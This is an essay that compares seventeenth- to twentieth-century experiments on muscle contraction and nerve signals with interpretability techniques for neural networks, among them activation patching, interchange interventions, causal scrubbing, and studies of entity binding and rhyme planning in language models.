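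Borelli argued against explaining contraction without the juice. In Steno's geometrical model, slanted fibres run between two flat tendons, and the muscle can change shape without anything entering it. If the fibres turn from 30° to 40° to the tendons while the tendons stay the same distance apart, each fibre becomes 22% shorter and the volume stays the same. Borelli objected that this arrangement can hold up a weight but cannot lift it. He had a point, since the model describes the shape of a muscle whose fibres have shortened but does not explain what shortens them. But Steno had not claimed to explain that. He said only that a muscle could thicken without spirits, and that nobody had proved that anything flowed in. As Castel-Branco points out, he did not deny that spirits exist.

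The syringe experiment could not rule out a spirit too fine to take up any space. Gysel notes that Swammerdam himself did not abandon such spirits and wrote of a subtle matter that reaches the moving fibres in an instant. Such a spirit could not inflate a muscle, but it could carry a signal to it. The balloon theory claimed both that something travels down the nerve and that it fills the muscle, and the motionless drop was evidence only against the second claim.

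Physicians continued to discuss animal spirits well into the eighteenth century. Boerhaave dismissed Swammerdam's case against them in 1730, several years before he published Swammerdam's book. Other writers, influenced by Newton, replaced the nerve juice with an "aether" that carried vibrations.

### Eels, frogs and frozen blood

The inflation theory later returned, with blood in place of spirits. Barzellotti, an Italian professor of medicine writing in 1809, describes a theory from Prochaska of Prague in which blood rushes into tiny vessels lying across the muscle fibres, widening the fibres and so shortening them. This theory also predicts that a muscle swells when it contracts, so the old test was useful again.

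Blane gave *A lecture on muscular motion* to the Royal Society in November 1788. In the experiment that Barzellotti attributes to him, Blane put the back half of an eel into a flask of water and narrowed the neck until it was no wider than a thermometer tube. He then pricked the tail with a fine iron wire. The eel contracted strongly, but the water level did not change. He got the same result after cutting the eel into more pieces.

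Barzellotti was suspicious of this result because moving the wire should itself have changed the water level. In his own version, he coated the nerve of half a frog with tin and put the half-frog in a vessel of water with a thin side tube. Touching the tin to a piece of silver made the muscles contract repeatedly, so he could keep watching the level after he had stopped moving anything, and it stayed the same.

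Experiments on the whole arm were less consistent. In Goddard's experiment, the water fell slightly when the man tensed his muscles. When the English surgeon Anthony Carlisle tried a similar design in the early 1800s, the water rose by six to eight inches. The two men could not both have been measuring the muscle alone. Goddard's result could have come from blood leaving the arm, and Carlisle's from the arm bulging or sliding a little further into the case. The eel and frog experiments avoided these problems because the tissue was not connected to the rest of a living body.

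Barzellotti then recognized that the smallest parts of the muscle might swell with blood while the spaces between them shrank by the same amount, leaving the total volume unchanged. Measuring the whole muscle could not rule this out, so he interfered with the blood instead. He chilled muscles, and some whole frogs, until he was convinced that the blood in their vessels had coagulated, and they still contracted when he stimulated them electrically. This was a better test of Prochaska's theory, because coagulated blood could not flow into the muscle's parts and swell them. It did not rule out the possibility that some other fluid swelled those parts while the spaces between them shrank.

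Twentieth-century instruments finally detected a change in volume. Baskin and Paolini (1966), in *Muscle Volume Changes*, measured single twitches of a frog's thigh muscle. The volume rose quickly, then fell, then returned to its starting value. The changes were around 0.00001 cubic centimetres per gram of muscle, roughly one part in 100,000. The volume increased further when the muscle was free to shorten. So a muscle does change volume when it contracts, and even swells slightly at first, but this does not help the balloon theory, since a swelling of just 1% would be about a thousand times larger.

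Researchers still disagree about whether a muscle's volume changes slightly. *Geometric models to explore mechanisms of dynamic shape change in skeletal muscle* cites evidence that volume stays constant in whole muscles, single fibres and the filaments inside them, and some evidence that it doesn't. In one scanning study, a human calf muscle lost 1.6% of its volume when stretched, although errors in tracing the muscle's outline by hand may explain this. *Modelling extracellular matrix and cellular contributions to whole muscle mechanics* adds that volume changes have often been within the measuring device's error, but that recent studies report some during long, tiring contractions.

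### From a tapped beam to an electrical signal

Swammerdam himself suggested that what travels down a nerve is like the motion in a long beam when somebody taps one end. A person with an ear against the other end hears the tap almost at once, although no material has moved along the beam. The motionless drop fitted this idea, but it fitted every other theory that didn't involve a bulky fluid equally well. Testing the comparison would have required a different measurement, such as the speed of the signal.

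Nobody measured that speed for almost two centuries. In the meantime, the Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller treated contraction as a property of the muscle itself, which he called irritability, and explicitly rejected electricity as an explanation. Galvani then found by chance that electricity from outside could make a frog's muscle contract, and in 1791 he argued that the natural signal was electrical too. His experiments made this plausible but did not establish it, because an outside stimulus can make a muscle contract without being the natural signal, as scissors do.

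Emil du Bois-Reymond supplied more direct evidence in 1848, when he used a sensitive galvanometer to detect a current in an active frog nerve. Soon afterwards, Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast the signal travels. He stimulated a nerve at two points, one further from the muscle than the other, and compared the delays before the muscle contracted:

speed = distance between the points / difference in delay

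Helmholtz estimated that the nerve signal travels at about 27 metres per second. At that speed, moving the stimulus 4 cm further from the muscle delays the contraction by about 1.5 milliseconds. Vibrations travel through wood at thousands of metres per second, so his result was strong evidence against taking Swammerdam's comparison of the signal to a vibration in wood literally. The signal was also far too slow to be a current running along a simple wire.

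Du Bois-Reymond's current might still have been a by-product of the signal. In 1868 Julius Bernstein found that the electrical disturbance moves along the nerve at about the same speed as the signal Helmholtz had timed, as one would expect if the two were the same. Bernstein later explained the disturbance as a change in voltage across the nerve's membrane, with each stretch of membrane setting off the next.

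This accounts for the signal in the nerve but not for the shortening of the muscle. Physiologists proposed the modern explanation in 1954. Two sets of protein filaments slide past each other, so the muscle shortens without filling with anything. By then they also knew that the end of the nerve releases a tiny amount of a chemical, acetylcholine, which triggers the contraction. Swammerdam was therefore wrong to think that nothing material passes from the nerve to the muscle, but the quantity is far too small to have moved his drop.

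## How does activation patching work, and how far does it match the muscle experiment?

Swammerdam removed parts of his frogs, such as the brain, and saw which movements stopped. He also irritated nerves and saw which movements started. Researchers make both kinds of change to neural networks, and they can also make a third kind that Swammerdam could not, called activation patching. They record the state of one part of the network while it processes one input, then put that state into the same part while the network processes another input. Huang and Chang used this technique on the network that counts shapes.

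### Three runs of the same network

The method needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Paris" and "Rome". A researcher then runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
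2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the scores it gives to possible next words.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again. When the calculation reaches a chosen component, the researcher replaces that component's activations with the saved ones, and the calculation carries on from there.

If the model now answers "Paris", although the prompt mentions only the Colosseum, the component must carry information that the model uses to choose the city. The researcher can repeat the patched run for every layer, or patch single attention heads to locate the information more precisely. Attention heads are the units of an attention layer, and each moves information between words in its own way.

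A common readout is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Researchers usually rescale it so that they can compare results across prompts:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result, and a negative effect means it pushed the model even further towards "Rome". Suppose the difference in scores is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The effect is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

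The probability of "Paris" would be a worse readout because it can hide components that work against "Paris". In the corrupted run, this probability is often already close to zero, so these components can hardly lower it. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference in scores partly because it reveals them.

The other prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching into the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" help locate those that keep track of the language. A component with the same activations for both prompts will never show up, however important it is, because swapping them changes nothing.

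### Restoring and disrupting

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones disrupt the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call putting clean activations into a corrupted run denoising. Denoising tests whether a component's state is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

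The two directions can give different results. Suppose that a component C produces the answer from the states of two earlier components, A and B:

| How C works | Restoring A alone | Disrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| C needs only one of them | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Disrupting components one at a time would not reveal A and B if C needed just one of them, and restoring components one at a time would not reveal them if C needed both. Doing both experiments distinguishes the two cases.

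Swammerdam's early experiments also tested both necessity and sufficiency. Removing a frog's brain showed that the brain was necessary for swimming, and stroking a cut nerve showed that stimulating the nerve was sufficient for a contraction.

A component that is sufficient in this sense may compute little of the answer itself. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the later unit alone brings the answer back, but only because its saved activation already reflects what the attention head did in the clean run. For the same reason, restoring a network's entire last layer always gives an effect of 1 but reveals nothing about how the network reached its answer.

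An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it. In path patching, the researcher lets the new activation reach only one later component, while the others still receive the original. This can distinguish mechanisms that give the same result under ordinary patching. Suppose disrupting A changes the output of C. A might act on C only through B, or it might act on C directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching only the direct path from A to C changes C's output in the second case but not in the first.

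Ablation is simpler, because it needs no second prompt. The researcher sets a component's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and checks how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. But either method removes all the information the component carries. If an ablation ruins the answer "Rome", the lost information may be the landmark, the language, or the fact that the sentence is about a place. Other components can also compensate for the missing one, making it look less important than it was.

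All of these methods are in current use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score how good an answer is, offers patching in both directions as well as zero ablation. Disrupting is the default. The library's two inputs are an answer people preferred and one they did not, and an effect of 1 means the patch completely removed the network's preference.

### Where patching came from

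Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding out how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a patient directly, but it may also lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in language models, treating units inside a model as mediators between its input and output.

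Two studies from 2022 helped make patching a standard tool. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it to study where language models recall facts. They added random noise to the numbers representing the name of a landmark or other subject, then restored the original activations in parts of the model. They concluded that recall happens mainly in the middle layers, while the model processes the last piece of the subject's name. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit of attention heads, partly by path patching.

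Zhang and Nanda repeated versions of both experiments with different settings, and the results changed. In the larger model GPT-2 XL, random noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than the one they got by replacing the subject with another real one, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The ratio depended on how many layers they restored at once. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, they found different attention heads depending on how they corrupted the input. With either method, they found at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name into the answer.

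These differences matter for the same reason that the glue on Swammerdam's syringe did. A conclusion from patching depends on the auxiliary assumption that corrupting the input removes the information of interest and leaves the rest of the network working normally. Zhang and Nanda suspect that random noise violates this assumption, and they recommend replacing the subject with another real one instead.

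### Adding three numbers

Patching can show that a network uses a component, but researchers usually want to know what the network uses it for. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate a way to test this with an imaginary network that adds three digits, *a* + *b* + *c*. It might add *a* and *b* first, store the sum at some location, and then add *c*. Or it might add *b* and *c* first and store that sum at the same location. Its answers would be correct either way.

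An interchange intervention is activation patching used to test a precise prediction. A researcher runs the network on a "source" input and saves the activations at a chosen location. The researcher then runs the network on a "base" input, replacing the activations at that location with the saved ones. Finally, the researcher makes the corresponding swap in a hypothesised algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

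In the example from Geiger and colleagues, the base is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6). If the location stores *a* + *b*, the patch brings in 4 + 5 = 9. The network then adds its own *c*, 3, and outputs 12. If the location stores *b* + *c*, the patch brings in 5 + 6 = 11, the network adds its own *a*, 1, and the output is again 12. An output of 12 would show that the network uses the location, but it would not favour either hypothesis.

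Changing one digit of the source solves this problem. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the output is still 12 if the location stores *a* + *b*, but it is 14 + 1 = 15 if the location stores *b* + *c*. If the network does not use the location, the output stays at 6 with either source.

An output of 12 from (4, 5, 9) would be evidence against *b* + *c*, but it would not prove *a* + *b*. A location that stored *c* alone would also give 12, because 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The source (4, 5, 6) is useful after all here, since it would give only 9 if the location stored *c*. The table lists the outputs for every combination of digits that the location might store, with a third source added:

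| What the location stores | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| *b* | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 | 13 |

For each digit that the location stores, the patch raises the output by the difference between the source's digit and the base's. Every digit in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than in the base, so the output shows only how many digits the location stores. The digits in (2, 4, 7) are higher by 1, 2 and 4. Every combination of these differences has a different total, so a single patch from this source distinguishes all eight possibilities.

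Geiger and colleagues meant their pair of inputs only as an illustration. They accept a hypothesis only if the network and the algorithm agree for every possible pair of base and source inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 make 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs, which a computer can check quickly in a small network.

Successful swaps, however many, cannot distinguish a location that stores the sum of *a* and *b* from one that stores the two digits separately. In the second case, a patch would copy both digits, the network would add them later, and every output would be the same.

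A researcher would have to examine the location itself to tell the difference. Since 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 are equal, a location that stores only the sum should have the same activations for both. If the activations differed, the location would contain more than the sum, though the network might not use the extra information. The researcher could also look for a part of the location, or a direction in its activations, that carries *a* alone, and swap only that.

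Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses swaps that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that the location stores *a* + *b*. While the network processes (1, 2, 3), the researcher replaces the location's activations with those from (2, 1, 7). In both inputs *a* + *b* is 3, so the output should stay at 6. If the location stores *b* + *c* instead, the output will be 1 + 8 = 9.

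A location that the network ignores would pass this test too. Causal scrubbing guards against this by also using activations from other, randomly chosen inputs to replace those of every component that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the network's answers depend on those components, the answers will go wrong.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match a hypothesis on every swap, so researchers report how often they do:

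interchange intervention accuracy = swaps that give the predicted output / all swaps tried

This measure is now standard. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses it to score how well a hypothesised algorithm describes a language model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the underlying theory, which treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models and defines an interchange intervention as an operation on either.

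The score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose that a network really stores *b* + *c* and a researcher tests the hypothesis that it stores *a* + *b*. The wrong hypothesis predicts the right output only if *a* differs between the source and the base by the same amount as *c* does. It scores 6.7% if the researcher picks the numbers at random from 1 to 10, but 100% if every pair is like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), where *a* and *c* both differ by 3.

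In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ran the addition experiment on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, and tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. In the first four layers, they could find and swap each number separately, but by layer 11 only the total was left.

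In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other two pairs, probably because the model processes text from left to right and can combine the second number with the first before it reaches the third. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and that the network does not move through the calculation in discrete steps.

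The hypothesis that a layer stores the total of all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. A swap there carried over all three numbers, so the output was the same whether or not the network had already added them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this hypothesis trivial. A hypothesis can score perfectly without being a good explanation.

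Intermediate scores are harder still to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a completely misleading one in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained GPT-2 small to judge whether "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" is true, where *p*, *q* and *r* are simple statements about whether certain items in the prompt match. The model was right 99.7% of the time. The hypothesis they tested, that a location in layer 7 stores the final answer, scored about 78%.

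Li and colleagues looked for groups of inputs within which the swaps nearly always worked. They found two such groups, one where "*p* and *q*" is false and one where it is true. Swaps between the groups often failed, as one would expect if the location stores only *r*. When "*p* and *q*" is false, the final answer is the value of *r*, so a location that stores *r* seems to store the answer.

The score can be misleading. If *p*, *q* and *r* are independent and each true half the time, a location that stores only *r* will behave as if it stored the final answer on 81% of random swaps. A score of 78% is therefore no reason to think that the hypothesis is roughly right. Li and colleagues improved the hypothesis by using the swaps where it failed. They added "*p* and *q*" as a separate variable, found where the model represents it, and repeated the analysis until they had recovered the whole calculation.

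Pîslar and colleagues instead combined several hypotheses, each for a different set of inputs. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, each hypothesis they combined fitted at most about half of the inputs perfectly on its own, while one combination fitted 88%. The combination describes the network better, but every added hypothesis gives the researcher more freedom to fit the results.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out a more basic limitation. Interchange intervention accuracy uses only the hypothesised algorithm's output, so two algorithms that predict the same output after every swap will always score the same, however differently they work internally.

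They built a method around this observation. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what colour coconuts are, and the options are labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is the second option, so the model should answer C. The researcher then swaps in activations from another question whose fourth option is correct. If these activations carry the position of the correct option, the model should now answer A.

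The researcher can state this prediction without any theory of how the model finds the correct option. On the *MIB* tasks, the method did about as well as one that used predictions from a complete algorithm. A high score in this test is good evidence that the activations carry the position, but not evidence about how the model computed it.

### Cutting, irritating and measuring

The steps of the muscle experiments correspond roughly to steps in research on networks:

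| In the frog | In the network |
|---|---|
| Removing the brain or cutting a nerve | Ablating a component |
| Irritating the nerve | Putting an activation into a component |
| The muscle contracts | The network's answer changes |
| The drop of water moves or stays still | A readout inside the network changes or stays the same |

Cutting a nerve is much like ablation, since both remove whatever the part was contributing. Irritating a nerve resembles patching less closely, because scissors set off the nerve without reproducing any particular signal that the brain would have sent. A patch inserts a state that the network produced for another input, so the researcher knows what the state should represent if the hypothesis is right. To do the same, Swammerdam would have needed to copy the exact state of one frog's nerve into another's.

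The most important similarity is in the choice of what to measure. The balloon theory and its rivals all predicted that the muscle would contract and differed only on its volume, so Swammerdam had to measure the volume.

When both hypotheses predict that an interchange intervention will give 12, the researcher is in the same position as someone who has only watched the muscle contract. The researcher can keep the same readout and change the intervention, for example by replacing (4, 5, 6) with (4, 5, 9). This works if the hypotheses predict different outputs for at least one swap. If no swap separates them, as with a location that stores *a* and *b* without adding them, the researcher has to measure something inside, as Swammerdam did.

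A researcher can build a fairly close equivalent of the sealed syringe for the addition network by changing only *c*, for instance from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 2, 7), and comparing the activations at the location before and after. The activations should change if the location stores *b* + *c* but stay the same if it stores only *a* + *b*, just as the drop should stay in place if nothing flows into the muscle.

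However, a change in the activations would be less informative than a rising drop. Geiger and colleagues note that the activations at a location may vary with *c* even if the network does not use that variation. Unchanged activations would therefore be strong evidence against *b* + *c*. If the activations did change, researchers would need another swap to find out whether the network uses the difference.

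### Relevance and role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare research on networks with the history of neuroscience, and one of their principles concerns this limitation of interventions. They distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is what it does to help produce that behaviour. The effect of an intervention can fit several accounts of that role.

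They advise researchers to state what operation a component performs and to derive predictions that rival accounts do not make. The predictions should cover where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which will hardly change. Swammerdam used his drop of water to test a prediction of the last kind.

One of their examples comes from zebra finches. When researchers temporarily silenced a brain region involved in song, the birds' singing suffered at once. When they destroyed the region permanently, the singing suffered for a while and then recovered. If song required the region's own activity, destroying it should have been at least as harmful in the long run. The sudden silencing impaired song because it also disturbed regions further along the pathway. A researcher who had only silenced the region would have had good evidence that it was relevant, but could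 easily have been wrong about its role.

Another example shows how several interventions together can distinguish between mechanisms. When a mouse has to wait before moving, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain are active during the delay, and their activity predicts what the mouse will do. Each side might maintain this activity independently, the two sides might back each other up, or each might depend on the other.

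Researchers briefly silenced one side. Its activity was off course at first but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can preserve the plan and help to restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have shown where the recovery came from. As with components A and B, you detect a backup by disrupting both parts at once.

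### What a network allows that a frog does not

Geiger and colleagues describe neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which researchers can observe and change any detail. This removes several difficulties Swammerdam faced. The muscles he tested grew tired, and no two squeezes of a nerve were exactly alike. A network with fixed weights performs the same calculation every time it receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some computers. The patch therefore causes any other difference between a patched run and an unpatched one.

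An activation patching setup is also easier to check than Swammerdam's glued syringe. A researcher can patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing, and then replace an entire layer with its clean activations, which should fully restore the clean answer. If either check fails, the code has an error. Passing both rules out the equivalent of a leak in the syringe, but it doesn't prove that a more selective patch is a fair test.

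Researchers can also measure far more than Swammerdam could, but this makes it harder to decide what to measure. The balloon theory was about volume, so he knew to measure volume. The hypothesis that a network stores *a* + *b* does not specify where in the network the sum should be or what it should look like. In the version of GPT-2 small that Pîslar and colleagues trained, each layer produces 768 numbers for each of the prompt's six pieces of text, or 4,608 in total. The sum might be in one of those numbers or in a pattern across hundreds. Pîslar and colleagues had to use a separate training procedure to search for it before they could make any swaps.

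## When have interventions separated rival mechanisms in a trained network?

The network that adds three digits was imaginary, and its possible mechanisms were easy to list. Two studies from 2025 applied similar reasoning to real language models. One examined how a model finds which item in a text goes with which person, and the other examined whether a model chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line.

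### Position, label or pointer

A model given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer "Who loves pie?", so it must link each person to the right food. The prevailing explanation was a positional mechanism, in which the model identifies that pie is in the second clause and then retrieves the person from that clause. The best evidence for it came from texts with only two or three clauses.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this explanation against two others. In the lexical mechanism, the model searches by the word in the question. When asked what Ann loves, it looks for the food labeled "Ann". In the reflexive mechanism, the model holds a pointer to the answer itself and follows it to where the answer appears in the text.

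A pointer to the answer is useful because these models process text from left to right. The activations at a word can therefore reflect only that word and the ones before it. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "tea" can include the label "Tim", but not the other way around, so a search by label can answer "What does Tim love?" but not "Who loves tea?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that for the second question, an earlier step must supply a pointer to "Tim".

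To separate the three mechanisms, they wrote pairs of texts that arrange the same people and foods differently. In one pair, the base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the activations at the end of the source prompt into the same place in the base run. The model's new answer depends on what those activations carry:

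| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing the model uses | tea |

Like the source (2, 4, 7) in the addition example, this pair distinguishes all the hypotheses, because each makes a different prediction. Any result other than "jam" would count against the prevailing explanation.

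Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. All nine did two of the ten kinds of retrieval task, and two did all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 clauses, much longer than the texts that had supported the positional explanation.

Position largely determined the answer when the source question concerned the first or last clause. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, still more than the 5% expected from picking a clause at random. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the clause predicted by the positional mechanism. The model seemed to represent position only roughly and to miss by a clause or two.

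The other two mechanisms mattered most in the middle of the list, and how much the model used each depended on the answer's position in its clause. When the answer came last, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism. When it came first, the model used the reflexive mechanism, as one would expect from left-to-right processing. When it was in the middle of the clause, the model used both.

### Was it really a pointer?

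"Pie" is also the correct answer to the source question. If the model had already found that answer, the patch might have copied it, and the model would have said "pie" without using any pointer.

To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made new pairs in which the answer to the source question is a food absent from the base text, such as cod. If patching copies the answer itself, the model should output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. When they patched the same layer as before in the smallest Gemma model, it did not output "cod".

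The model's failure to say "cod" after the first patch could still have been misleading if the model had a general block against naming foods that are not in the text. But repeating the patch one layer later, by which point the model had retrieved its answer, made it say "cod", so nothing was blocking the word. Swammerdam's experiment with the glued syringe lacked this kind of check.

### Putting the mechanisms together

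None of the three mechanisms explained the results alone, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in a formula that gives every clause *i* a score:

score(*i*) = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve centred on the clause that the positional mechanism picks out, and its width varies along the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a bonus to a single clause. For a list of 20 clauses, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers.

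They fitted these numbers to results from the smallest Gemma model, on a task where each clause contained three items. Each of the three mechanisms can point to any of 20 clauses, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. They ran 150 patches for each combination, fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations, and kept 15% for the final test. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched the model's average probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match.

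| Version of the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the position term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, one exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
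| Every clause equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula, which averages 0.95, and exact position alone, which averages 0.44. This comparison understates how well the older explanation can do, because allowing the position to be imprecise raises its average to about 0.76 without the other mechanisms. The evidence for a mixture is the remaining gap between 0.76 and 0.95, together with the finding that removing the lexical or reflexive term worsens the results most where one would expect it to.

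A score of 0.95 describes an average over many patches, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts, and a flat guess already scores about 0.5. But the test used combinations left out of the fitting, so the close match is not just a result of having 44 numbers to adjust.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the texts by putting filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. As the texts grew, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one became very imprecise in the first half of the list. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

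### The mixture in other models

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) later ran the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks and found the same three mechanisms in different proportions. Thirteen of the models mark word order the same way in every attention layer. The other nine are hybrids, which vary this marking between layers or omit it from some.

Enouen and Galhotra counted only the answers that matched one of the three predictions. Position was the most common in all thirteen standard models, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism came first in all nine hybrids. Position's share ranged from 65% in one Qwen model down to 22% in a small Gemma hybrid. The lowest share in a standard model, about 37%, was just above the highest in a hybrid, about 35%. If many of the excluded answers were near misses by the positional mechanism, as in the earlier study, its true role is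 larger.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had trained the same way except for their attention design. Removing the word-order marking from the layers that can attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones.

They then used the mechanisms to predict behaviour. A model that searches by content should be good at collecting everything relevant but bad at telling similar labels apart. The small hybrid scored 81% at returning several values from a long text, compared with 35% for the standard model. When the models had to pick one of four labels that shared half their words, the standard model scored 85% and the hybrid 57%. These results are useful support because they measure ordinary behaviour, without patching, but they are not conclusive, since the change of design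 could have affected both tasks in some other way.

Training data can change the mixture of mechanisms too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used the same kind of paired inputs and reports that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while a model also trained on images mostly matched content.

Swammerdam's test of the balloon theory could only give a yes-or-no answer, since the drop would either rise or not. In the retrieval task, the model does use position, but how much depends on the model, the length of the list and the place in it. A single patch could not have shown this. Testing only the first and last clauses would have confirmed the positional mechanism, while a researcher who tested only the middle might have dismissed it.

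It is less certain whether the mechanisms work together on a single question or take turns on different ones, because averages over many patches could look the same either way. Some evidence suggests that they work together. The lexical mechanism had a stronger effect when it pointed to a clause near the one favoured by position, and a weaker effect when it pointed to one near the clause favoured by the reflexive mechanism. This effect of distance would be hard to explain if the model used only one mechanism at a time.

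### Does a model plan its rhymes?

The second study concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have planned, choosing "rabbit" as a likely ending before it wrote "His" and then composing a line to suit.

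In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan at the line break, the last point before the second line begins. They used a second network trained to imitate parts of Haiku in a more readable form. It has 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. At the line break, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

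To find out whether Haiku used this information, they changed its own activations at the line break, either suppressing a feature or inserting one from another poem. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change at the line break | If the model plans | If it improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" | A different ending, with different words leading up to it | Little change |
| Insert "green" | A line that leads up to "green", even though it doesn't rhyme | An ending that rhymes with "grab it" |

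When "rabbit" was suppressed, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". The earlier words changed too, losing the comparison with "like a" because the line no longer ended in "rabbit". When "green" was inserted, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line about "the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". One of the successes they list ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

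The most informative control was to make the same change at other points in the carrot poem. The change had an effect only at the line break. If adding "green" at any point had made the model more likely to write "green", the result would have been weak evidence of planning.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan, but found that it did. They also labelled the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

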